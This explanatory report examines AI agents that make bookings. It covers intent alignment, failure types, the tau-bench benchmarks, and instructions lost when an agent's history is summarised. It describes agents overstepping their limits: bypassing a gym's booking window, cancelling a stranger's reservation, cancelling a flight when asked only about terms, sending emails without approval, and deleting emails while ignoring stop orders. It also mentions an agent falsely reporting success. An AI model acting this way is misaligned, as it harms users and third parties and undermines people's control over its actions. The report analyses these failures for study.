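# Keeping AI agents to the user's intent in multi-step tasks such as bookings

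## What does a user hand over when an agent makes a booking?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that can operate other software through what it writes. Where a chatbot answers a question about flights to Lisbon with a list, an agent can search the airline's site, fill in the passenger form and pay. Several companies began offering such agents to the public in 2026, and they advertise travel as one of the uses.

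To make a booking, the agent needs access to things that belong to the user, such as an inbox, a calendar and a means of payment, and it accepts a seller's terms in the user's name. It also takes over many small choices that the user never mentioned and may not have thought about. Consider a user who types:

> Book me a flight from Boston to Lisbon for a conference from Wednesday 12 to Friday 14 May, and a hotel near the venue, for under $1,500 in all. I must be home by Sunday evening.

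That thirty-six-word request leaves a lot open. The user doesn't mention a return flight, though the second sentence makes little sense without one. The user also doesn't name the venue, or say whether the fare should be refundable or what should happen if nothing fits under $1,500. A friend would fill in most of these details without noticing. An agent has to fill them in too, and the user pays for whatever it books.

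### The agent loop

The model reads its context and writes the next action. The context is the text available to the model at that point, made up of the instructions, the history so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web browser, a calendar, an email account or a payment service. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls, stores the history and enforces permissions.

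These parts work in a loop. The harness passes the context to the model, which writes an action, such as a flight search with two airports and two dates. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

A model only produces text, which other software has to turn into a purchase. Designers can therefore put safeguards outside the model, where they still work if the model goes wrong. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes such a design for Muse, Meta's personal agent. The harness (the software around the model) runs in an isolated compartment of a cloud computer and has no access to the user's real credentials. Everything it sends outside passes through a separate checker, the Sentinel, which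 the agent cannot override.

For the Lisbon request, a run might go as follows. A state-changing action is one that alters something outside the conversation.

| Step | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the user's calendar for that week | Reads only |
| 2 | Finds the venue and the opening time on the conference website | Reads only |
| 3 | Searches for flights out and back | Reads only |
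| 4 | Searches for hotels near the venue | Reads only |
| 5 | Compares combinations against the $1,500 limit and the Sunday deadline | Reads only |
| 6 | Places a temporary hold on a fare | Changes state: other buyers cannot take that seat |
| 7 | Enters the user's name and passport number in the airline's form | Changes state: the airline now has the data |
| 8 | Pays for the flight | Changes state: money leaves the account |
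| 9 | Reserves the hotel with the user's card | Changes state: the hotel sets a room aside |
| 10 | Adds the trip to the calendar and reports to the user | Changes state: the calendar has new entries |

A mistake in the first five steps does no immediate harm, but it carries forward. If the agent searches for the wrong departure date in step 3, the user will end up with the wrong ticket even if every later step goes perfectly. The order of the later steps also matters, because step 8 commits the user to a flight before step 9 has secured a room. If the last affordable hotel fills up in between, the user has a ticket to Lisbon but no room within the budget. Websites also don't clearly mark which actions only retrieve information and which change something. A button labelled "Continue" may open another page or complete a sale.

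### Instruction, intent and interests

The agent has to choose the user's departure day before it can search. Nonstop flights from Boston to Lisbon generally leave in the evening and land the next morning. Suppose the conference opens late on Wednesday morning, the user is speaking that afternoon, and the agent finds three combinations of flight and hotel.

The cheapest option, at $1,150, leaves on Wednesday 12 May and returns on Friday 14 May. Those are the dates in the request, so an agent that copies them into a search form will get this trip. But the user would land on Thursday, a day after their talk. The second option costs $1,380 and leaves on Tuesday evening. It arrives a few hours before the opening, which is plainly what the user meant. The third option leaves on Monday. It allows a proper night's sleep before the talk and would probably do the user the most good, but it costs $1,560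 and takes another day away from home.

The literal instruction points to Wednesday, the user's intent to Tuesday and the user's wider interests, arguably, to Monday. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, treats instructions, intent and interests as separate targets for an AI system. It also considers revealed preferences, informed preferences and moral values, and finds limits in all six.

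An agent that follows instructions can take them too literally. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Intent is a better target but a more demanding one, because the agent must know enough about customs and institutions to understand what people imply. In the Lisbon case, it has to know that people who travel to a conference want to be there when it starts.

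Gabriel goes beyond intent because people can intend things that are misinformed or harmful. A user may not know, for example, that their passport expires in April. An agent that served the user's interests would avoid some of these errors, and Gabriel thinks disagreement about the core of human well-being is fairly narrow. But interests are an awkward standard to act on when making a booking. The agent that buys the Monday flight overrules an explicit budget because of its own opinion about sleep. The user's interests are a good reason to mention the Monday flight and the passport, but they don't authorize the agent to spend the extra money.

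Intent is therefore the sensible standard for most bookings, as long as it means what the user wants from the task, including conditions they didn't state but would insist on if asked, such as arriving in time for the talk.

An agent with access to old emails might try to infer these unsaid conditions from past behaviour. Preferences inferred this way are roughly what Gabriel means by revealed preferences. But many different preferences fit the same behaviour. Five past bookings with a layover could mean that the user likes low fares, collects points with one airline, or used to travel to cities without a direct flight. The agent can also learn little from past behaviour about situations the user has rarely faced, and this may be the user's first conference talk.

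In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This idea, later known as intent alignment, concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned. By the same reasoning, an agent that books the Wednesday flight because it believes the user wants it is aligned, even though the user misses their talk as a result.

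Intent alignment is thus not enough for a good booking, and it is also hard to verify. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and that "what H wants" is even more problematic. Someone who sees only the wrong ticket cannot tell whether the agent was trying to help and guessed badly or was pursuing something else, such as finishing the task quickly. The definition is still useful as a reminder that a well-meaning agent may be unreliable.

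### Side effects, and why bookings are a hard case

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for, whether it affects the user or someone else. If the agent buys a second ticket to Lisbon because the first payment page seemed to freeze, the second ticket is a side effect. So is travel insurance that the agent accepted because the box was already ticked, or an email telling the conference organisers that the user will attend the dinner. The fare for the first ticket is not a side effect, because the task called for it. Christiano's well-meaning assistant can cause side effects because it does not realise what an action will do, or because it does not know that the user would mind.

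Bookings expose users to this more than most tasks people give a language model. A chatbot's poor answer does little harm until somebody acts on it, but the charge for a booking agent's mistake may already be on the user's credit card statement when they first hear of it. Seats and rooms are also limited, so the agent's booking keeps anyone else from taking that place, and a place it gives up by mistake may be gone when it tries again.

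A booking involves other people at almost every step. An agent might reserve rooms at three hotels, keep the best and cancel the other two just before the free cancellation deadline. This serves the user's intent and interests, since they get a good room and pay nothing extra, but the other two hotels have turned guests away for nothing. Gabriel points out that an action can be in someone's interest without their being entitled to it, and suggests that principles could let people direct an AI system within limits set by harm to others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user should count, or whether developers should also find ways to weigh the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. For hotel reservations, the answer depends partly on trade custom, since many human travellers do the same thing, but an agent can do it for every user on every trip.

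Bookings also differ in how easily they can be undone. Some hotel rooms are free to cancel until the day before, while some fares lose their whole value at the moment of purchase. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) distinguishes mistaken purchases, which may be refundable, from intimate disclosures, which cannot be taken back. A booking can involve both, since an airline that refunds a fare has still seen the passport number.

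### Four kinds of failure

When a booking goes wrong, the cause usually lies in one of four places, and each needs a different remedy.

An agent that misreads the request works towards the wrong goal from the start. For example, it might mistake 12 and 14 May for the flight dates and then carry out the remaining steps competently, but for the wrong trip. A well-chosen question to the user could prevent this.

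Drift means that the agent departs further from the original instructions as the task goes on. The agent begins with the right limit of $1,500. Many pages of hotel listings later, it is comparing rooms by guest rating, and it chooses one that brings the total to $1,610. It understood the budget at step 1, so asking the user a question then would not have helped.

An agent overreaches when it pursues the user's goal by means the user did not authorise. To get the cheapest room, for example, it might use a corporate discount code it found in an old email from the user's former employer. Or it might cancel a dental appointment that clashes with the only suitable flight. In both cases, the user gets the booking they wanted. Limiting what the agent can access or change is the natural defence against overreach, but it doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket with a card it is allowed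 to use.

The remaining failures are errors in execution. The agent has the right goal, remembers it and stays within its authority, but it clicks on 11 June instead of 11 May or misspells the passenger's name.

The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. A ticket for the wrong day could come from misreading, drift or a slip in the date picker, and only a record of the agent's steps will show which. In a case Vogel recounts, an investor asked an agent to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table that cost $200 to cancel. The agent either misread "find" as "book" or understood the word and did more than it had permission to do.

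### Consumer agents in late 2026

That agent was Instinct, which its maker offers as a personal assistant. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent plans trips, books reservations and orders groceries, and that it has its own phone and computer, which it uses to ring businesses directly. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design such systems so that the people they call learn at the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

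In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, the journalist Sanuj Bhatia (2026) describes using the agent Instinct through WhatsApp and connecting it to a Gmail account. Instinct tracked flight prices, contacted airlines about missing points and shortlisted hotels for a trip. It also sent an email before Bhatia had approved the final text. According to reports that Bhatia cites, disconnecting the account does not delete the emails Instinct has already stored, and the user has to ask for that separately.

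Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and book travel, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse*. Users choose which apps it connects to and how much access it has, so they can let it read email but not send it, for instance. It can pay with a one-time card number that hides the real card details, and Meta says it checks with the user before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Sheasha writes that "Muse can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects the safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. Constantin mentions a Reuters finding that Meta was testing human contractors to place Muse's phone calls, so people may also handle the user's details.

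OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among their tasks. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works from a browser on its own cloud machine. Users can link a dot to over 4,000 apps, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI is releasing dots gradually to users on its Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans.

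A user can grant all of this access without the consent of the business the agent deals with. According to Vogel, major financial institutions reported in October 2026 that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. The chief executive of JPMorgan Chase said the bank would not let unvetted outside agents in, and the head of Schwab said the broker was blocking unauthorised ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared the data willingly.

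## How do booking agents go wrong, and how often?

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who works in AI, asked an AI agent to get him into popular gym classes. By his account, the agent booked further ahead than the gym allowed and then removed another member from a waitlist. Australia's ABC News reported the case on 10 August, and it became the best-known example of a booking agent harming someone other than its user.

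### The gym class

Bird's agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, a harness that lets people message their own agent through apps such as WhatsApp. Bird had already used the agent for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of the BBC's report.

The user first asked the agent to book him into a gym class. The gym let members book only a limited time ahead, but the agent found a way around the limit. Retellings of the ABC report differ on whether it could then book weeks ahead or months ahead.

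Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the ABC's account of what happened next. Bird asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent found that the booking software let it cancel other people's reservations, so it removed the person in first place. It then told Bird that it had "tested" this and that he had moved from fourth to third.

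Bird asked the agent to add the removed person back. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it replied, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The software had let one member remove another but would not let him undo the removal. Bird then had the agent write to the software provider about the flaws.

Reports differ on how much of this Bird asked for. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) leaves out his question about the waitlist and describes the agent as acting "without being asked". Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the agent to move him up, which is closer to an instruction. Schneier and Information Age say he asked whether it could. None of them says he asked for anyone to be removed, and Bird told the ABC that he never intended it. Still, any way of moving him from fourth to first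 on the waitlist would have put him ahead of people who were there before him, unless all three dropped out by themselves.

There are also doubts about whether the episode happened as Bird described it. Bird works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age reports that the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion dismissed the story for that reason. The ABC saw chat logs and screenshots, but Bird supplied them. He later declined to speak to the BBC and deleted his blog post about it without explaining why.

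Bird's post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, contains less detail than the ABC's report. He writes that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations, but doesn't mention a question about the waitlist or any particular person who lost a place. He uses the episode to argue that AI capabilities are still growing quickly. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, cites only the post and the ABC's report in its entry for the case, *Incident 1642*. The dozens of articles about the gym therefore rely on one man's account and the records he chose to share.

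### Repeating the case in a test

To test whether the model would behave this way, the security firm Aikido built an imitation gym website with the two weaknesses Bird had described and ran ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 in an April version of OpenClaw. The agent got around the site's seven-day limit on advance bookings in nine of the ten runs. In two of them it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own.

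The other members were fictional, but the agent wrote as if they were real. In the first run it told the user that "one real member did lose their spot" and that it should not have tried this on a real reservation. As in Bird's account, the agent described the cancellation as a test and recognised the harm only afterwards.

The experiment makes Bird's story more believable, because the same model did the same two things without being told to exploit a weakness. But the rates don't apply to ordinary bookings. All ten opening prompts directed the model to look at the workings behind the gym's website, which few people booking a Pilates class would think to do. Several also mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings, which a model could take as a hint to get around it. The Hacker News points out that Aikido published no comparison runs with a plain booking request. Without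 them, we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the prompts.

Aikido also switched off the model's extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), the researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often an agent goes wrong. If the agent cancels someone else's booking in two runs out of ten, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%.

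Another of Aikido's measurements is more informative about how such failures arise. The researchers sampled 16 decision points, where the model's most likely choice had an average probability of about 96%. A single step would therefore look almost predictable. But if the choices were independent, the agent would take the most likely option at all 16 points in only about 55% of runs. In the other 45%, it would choose something else at least once. Many of these deviations would be harmless, but one could cause a stranger to lose their place.

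Oliver Smith, who carried out the research at Aikido, offers two possible explanations. The first is that the model's safeguards respond too strongly to openly improper requests and too weakly to requests that only lead to something improper. A user who typed "cancel a stranger's booking" might get a refusal, while one who asked for a better place in the queue would not. The second is that the model stops taking the ethical context into account during a long series of actions. The gym case is pure overreach under the first explanation and partly drift under the second, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

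Anthropic had seen signs of the problem before release. According to The Hacker News, it reported some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in the model's system card, which describes Anthropic's own tests. In another of those tests, Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 8.50% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. Fewer needless refusals are better for users, and the figures don't show that this change made the model more likely to overstep. But developers who train a model to refuse less have to be careful that it still refuses when it should.

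Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the case could have happened with any harness and that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse such things. Aikido tested only one model, so its results neither support nor contradict his claim about the latest models.

### Complaints about Instinct

Instinct, the consumer agent that booked Vogel's investor a table with a $200 cancellation fee, drew several other complaints in its first months. Direct Message News reported them on 15 September 2026 in *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's*.

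In the most serious case, a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, but it cancelled the flight, and the user saw the cost only afterwards. The article also describes what appears to be the same $200 restaurant booking, and says that the user, a man in Los Angeles, had not authorised it. Another user temporarily lost access to Resy, a restaurant booking service, after Instinct made a large number of reservation attempts there.

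The flight and restaurant cases both rest on users' posts on X. No log of either run is public, so nobody outside the company can compare the users' wording with what the agent did. Even the type of fee is unclear, because Direct Message News calls the $200 a cancellation fee in its text and a no-show fee in its headline. The outlet relies on a Business Insider report for the Resy suspension.

Earlier complaints concerned email. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes testers who found that Instinct had sent emails without their consent and kept reading their inboxes after they revoked access. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the claim about unauthorized emails matches Bhatia's experience of an email that went out too early.

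Direct Message News concludes that such failures "are not edge cases", but a handful of posts cannot show how typical they are. It says the intelligence works and blames the "plumbing" of cards, cancellation windows and confirmation emails. That diagnosis is doubtful, because understanding a request includes knowing that a person who asks about cancellation terms may well want to keep the flight. No improvement to the payment system would give an agent that knowledge.

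### Sorting the cases

The table sets out the likeliest explanation for each case, using the four kinds of failure: misreading, drift, overreach and errors in execution.

| Case | What the user wanted | What the agent did | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, early bookings | A place in a class | Booked beyond the permitted window | Overreach |
| Gym, waitlist | To know whether he could move up | Removed another member | Overreach, possibly after a misreading |
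| Instinct, flight | The cancellation terms | Cancelled the flight | Misreading or an error in execution |
| Instinct, restaurant | A list of open tables | Booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee | Misreading or overreach |
| Instinct, Resy | A reservation | Made so many attempts that Resy suspended the account | Overreach or an error in execution |
| Instinct, email | A chance to approve the final text | Sent the email first | Overreach |

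The gym case is most easily classed as overreach, because the agent knew what Bird wanted but used means he had not authorised. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, linked the case to specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent had interpreted the goal literally. That seems wrong for the waitlist at least, because an agent that took Bird's question literally would have answered yes or no and left the list alone.

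The cancelled flight is harder to classify because we can't determine the cause from the user's post. Instinct may have misread "what are the terms for cancelling?" as a request to cancel. But some travel sites show the fee only after the customer has started to cancel, a screen or two before the final button. Instinct may have understood the question, gone there to find the terms, and then clicked the final button by mistake. The remedy is better understanding of requests in the first case and a harness that blocks the final click in the second.

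No case in the table is clearly drift, but that may only be because the users who report failures see the request and the result, not the steps in between, where drift happens. Execution errors are probably underrepresented too, since news outlets rarely report problems as small as a misspelled surname on a ticket.

Some errors stay hidden because the agent reports a success that never happened. Suppose the airline's site accepts the Lisbon traveller's payment details but is still waiting for the bank. The agent takes the "thank you" page as proof of purchase, adds the flight to the calendar as confirmed and tells the user the trip is booked. If the bank then declines the payment, the user has no ticket and may not find out until they try to check in, by which time the fare they could afford has gone. An agent can avoid this by looking for a ticket number or opening the reservation on the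 airline's site before it reports back.

### When a question becomes an order

In the waitlist and flight cases, and perhaps the restaurant table case, the user seems to have wanted information, but the agent changed something.

Part of the difficulty is that people often phrase orders as questions. "Can you book me a table for eight?" is normally a request to book the table, so replying "Yes, I can" wouldn't help. "Can I cancel this flight?" usually asks about the rules. "Can you move me up the list?" might be either, so the agent needs to consider what the user is likely to know already. For example, a user who doesn't yet know the cancellation fee has probably not decided to cancel.

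The gym case shows another way agents go wrong. Bird asked whether something was possible, and the agent described the removal as a test, which suggests that it was answering the question by experiment rather than mistaking it for an order. Trying an action is the surest way to find out whether software permits it. That is a good habit for a programmer working on a test copy of a system, where a failed experiment does no harm, but on a live booking site a successful experiment carries out the action.

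The same thing could happen to the Lisbon traveller after the trip is booked. They ask, "Could I still get home on Saturday instead?" The agent opens the airline's page for changing flights, selects Saturday and presses "Continue" to see whether it works. If the site treats that as acceptance, the traveller is charged a change fee when they had only asked a question. The agent could have answered it at no charge by reading the fare conditions.

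When a message could be either a question or a request to act, the agent should find the answer without changing anything, and offer to act. Acting when the user only wanted an answer can lose them a flight, which is much worse than making them send one more message to request the action.

### Testing an airline agent

Incidents show what can go wrong, but researchers estimate how often it does by giving agents the same set of tasks under controlled conditions and counting the failures.

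The best-known test for this kind of work is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the AI company Sierra introduced in 2024. In its airline tasks, the agent plays a customer service representative. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent can't see that states who the customer is and what they want. The agent can look up flights and make, change and cancel reservations in a simulated database. It also has a document with the airline's rules on baggage, refunds and changes. The software doesn't enforce all of these rules, so the agent is responsible for following them.

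Suppose a simulated customer holds the cheapest fare from Boston to Lisbon and wants to leave a day earlier. If the policy forbids changes to that fare, the agent should leave the reservation unchanged. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct run would have produced. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. A run passes only if both checks succeed, so an agent that books the right flight but adds an extra bag fails.

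Scoring this way has the great advantage of ignoring how convincing the agent sounded. An agent fails if it announces a change it never made. It also fails if it helps its own customer by cancelling someone else's seat, because the other reservation will no longer match. But the comparison covers only the final state, so an agent can pass even if it skipped a confirmation that the policy required.

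The expected answer can also be too narrow. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a task from a later version of the test in which a distressed customer wanted to change a ticket that did not permit changes. The designers expected the model to refuse. Instead, it noticed that the policy let the customer upgrade to a cabin whose tickets could be changed, and it proposed upgrading first and then changing the ticket. The test counted this as a failure, but Anthropic considered the solution legitimate. The customer would surely agree, though an airline that wrote its rules to prevent such changes might call it overreach. Unlike in the gym case, the model stayed within the written rules and took nothing from anyone else.

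### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent completes the same task, which matters to anyone who relies on it repeatedly. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k. An agent that gets nine bookings in ten right therefore has a probability of 0.9^8, or about 0.43, of getting eight in a row right.

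Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four trials and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.5. Researchers then average the estimates over all tasks.

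Programmers often use a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For p = 0.9 and k = 8, it is above 0.9999999. This is the right measure when someone can generate eight versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit bookings because a traveller can't buy eight tickets and keep the best.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43. Another agent might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth, perhaps because it cannot handle trips with two airlines. It also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.9 because repeating a task doesn't change the result. The second agent is much easier to use safely, since its users can learn to book two-airline trips themselves. But if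 a customer who hasn't learned this brings eight different trips chosen at random, the chance that all eight go well is 0.43 with either agent.

Early results were poor. In 2024 the best agent in the original study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

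Those scores are now out of date. Barres and colleagues published a successor, *τ²-Bench*, in 2025. It adds telephone support tasks in which the customer must also act, for example by changing a setting on their phone. In the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model scored 91.9% on the retail tasks and 99.3% on the telephone support tasks.

This is the same model that Bird used and Aikido tested. It could work almost perfectly as a service agent with a clear policy document, and still cancel a stranger's booking when working for one customer on a badly protected website. These results are compatible because the benchmark's policy spells out what the agent may do, while Bird's agent had no rule about other members' places and had to work out for itself that they were off limits.

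Scores also fall when the rules are harder to find. In March 2026, Shi and colleagues introduced *τ-Knowledge*, a set of banking tasks in which the agent must search about 700 documents for the relevant policies before it acts. The best model they tested succeeded in roughly a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. Newer models have appeared since, so the figure is a poor guide to the best agents today. But it shows how much a high score can depend on giving the agent the right rules.

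### What reliability includes

Even pass^k treats all failures alike. An agent that picks the wrong seat and one that buys a ticket to the wrong continent both score zero for the run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, draws on fields such as aviation, where engineers also ask how a system fails and how bad the consequences are. It proposes twelve measures in four groups.

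An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, using similar steps and resources. It is robust if it can cope when a tool fails, its environment changes or the user words the same request differently. For the Lisbon traveller, "I must be home by Sunday evening" and "I can't get back later than Sunday evening" should lead to the same flight.

Predictability is how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. If it is 95% sure about each of a hundred bookings, about 95 should be right. A user can work with an agent that often fails if it reports low confidence in the bookings it is likely to get wrong, because they can check those themselves. Safety, in the study's sense, covers how often the agent breaks its constraints and how serious the resulting harm is.

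Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 14 models, using tau-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as finding and combining information from the web. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports assessing capability and reliability separately when choosing an agent, although the two are related, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. The study dates from February 2026, so its finding doesn't extend to models released later.

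### Why nobody can read off an error rate

A traveller deciding whether to hand the Lisbon booking to an agent can't work out from the incidents or the benchmarks how many such bookings go wrong.

We can't calculate an error rate from these incidents without knowing the total number of transactions. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Instinct's maker says the agent has handled nearly $1 billion in transactions, about half of it in travel. At an average of $250 each, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be four million transactions. An error rate of one in a thousand would then mean 4,000 mistakes, of which the handful of complaints on X would be a tiny fraction. The same complaints would also be consistent with a far lower rate. People are more likely to post about an infuriating mistake, such as a cancelled flight, than about a hotel room that is further from the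 venue than it should be.

Complaints are an especially poor way to detect overreach, because the user often benefits from it. Bird, for example, got his early bookings, and the member who lost first place on the waitlist may never have learned that an agent was responsible. The case is public only because Bird spoke about it.

Benchmarks measure how often agents fail on a known set of tasks, but those tasks differ from real bookings. In tau-bench, the agent works for the airline, with purpose-built tools and one policy to follow, whereas a personal agent works for the traveller and has to use many websites that weren't designed for it, some of which try to sell insurance during the booking. The simulated customer has a script, but a real one may not know what they want until they see the prices. Researchers also chose the tasks, so a 90% score would match the real-world success rate only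 if people's bookings happened to be equally difficult. Finally, a company's agent includes a harness and permissions, which can prevent some of the model's mistakes or add new ones.

How often agents go wrong also depends on what counts as an error. A program that compares dates would pass the Wednesday flight to Lisbon, but a traveller who missed their talk because of it would consider the booking an error.

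The companies that run these agents could get much closer to an answer by drawing a random sample of completed bookings from their logs, asking the users whether each was what they wanted, and checking for effects on other people. To be 95% confident that fewer than one booking in a thousand goes wrong, a company would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen bookings and find no errors. With only ten flawless test runs, it could rule out only error rates above about 26% at the same confidence level.

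## Why does an agent lose track of its instructions during a long task?

The ten steps listed for the Lisbon trip leave out most of the work. Comparing hotels might mean opening a dozen listings, and an airline's checkout might take another dozen clicks. If the whole booking takes 50 actions, the agent has to keep to the user's conditions through all of them and could make a mistake at any one.

### How small errors add up

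If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the booking, the chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. This is the same arithmetic as pass^k, applied to the steps within one booking. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent gets through 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. By the same formula, that system would get all 20 steps right only 36% of the time.

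Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task, H steps, that an agent can complete with a given chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that would barely show in a test of single steps therefore lets the agent attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

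The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents break these assumptions, which sometimes helps the user and sometimes doesn't.

An agent is more likely to finish a long task correctly if it can fix its own mistakes. If it catches and repairs four out of five, its effective failure rate drops from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises to about 90%. Bookings have natural places to check for mistakes, such as the page that lists the passenger, dates and price before payment. If the agent doesn't notice a wrong date until it sees the receipt, the user has already paid.

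An agent's own earlier mistakes make things worse. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

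The researchers then edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether the models had added the latest number correctly. This is likely because language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a plausible continuation. By the same logic, a booking agent that skipped the cancellation terms on the first five hotel listings may be more likely to skip them on the sixth.

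Larger models coped better with a long history but not with one that contained errors. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering, though, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Adding numbers is much simpler than using a website, and Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. However, they also found the effect in more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

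### Conditions that disappear from the summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history approaches that limit, most harnesses have the model summarise the work so far, then replace the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent loses anything the summary leaves out, unless it can find it again elsewhere.

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. Goldman reports that Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue repeatedly tells the agent to stop while it keeps running commands.

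Yue said the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Yue was not certain this was the whole story. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored later orders to stop. Perhaps the harness held new messages back until the agent had finished its current run, but the published messages don't show whether it did.

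In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The user's rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing.

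When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, an error that repeating the rule doesn't correct.

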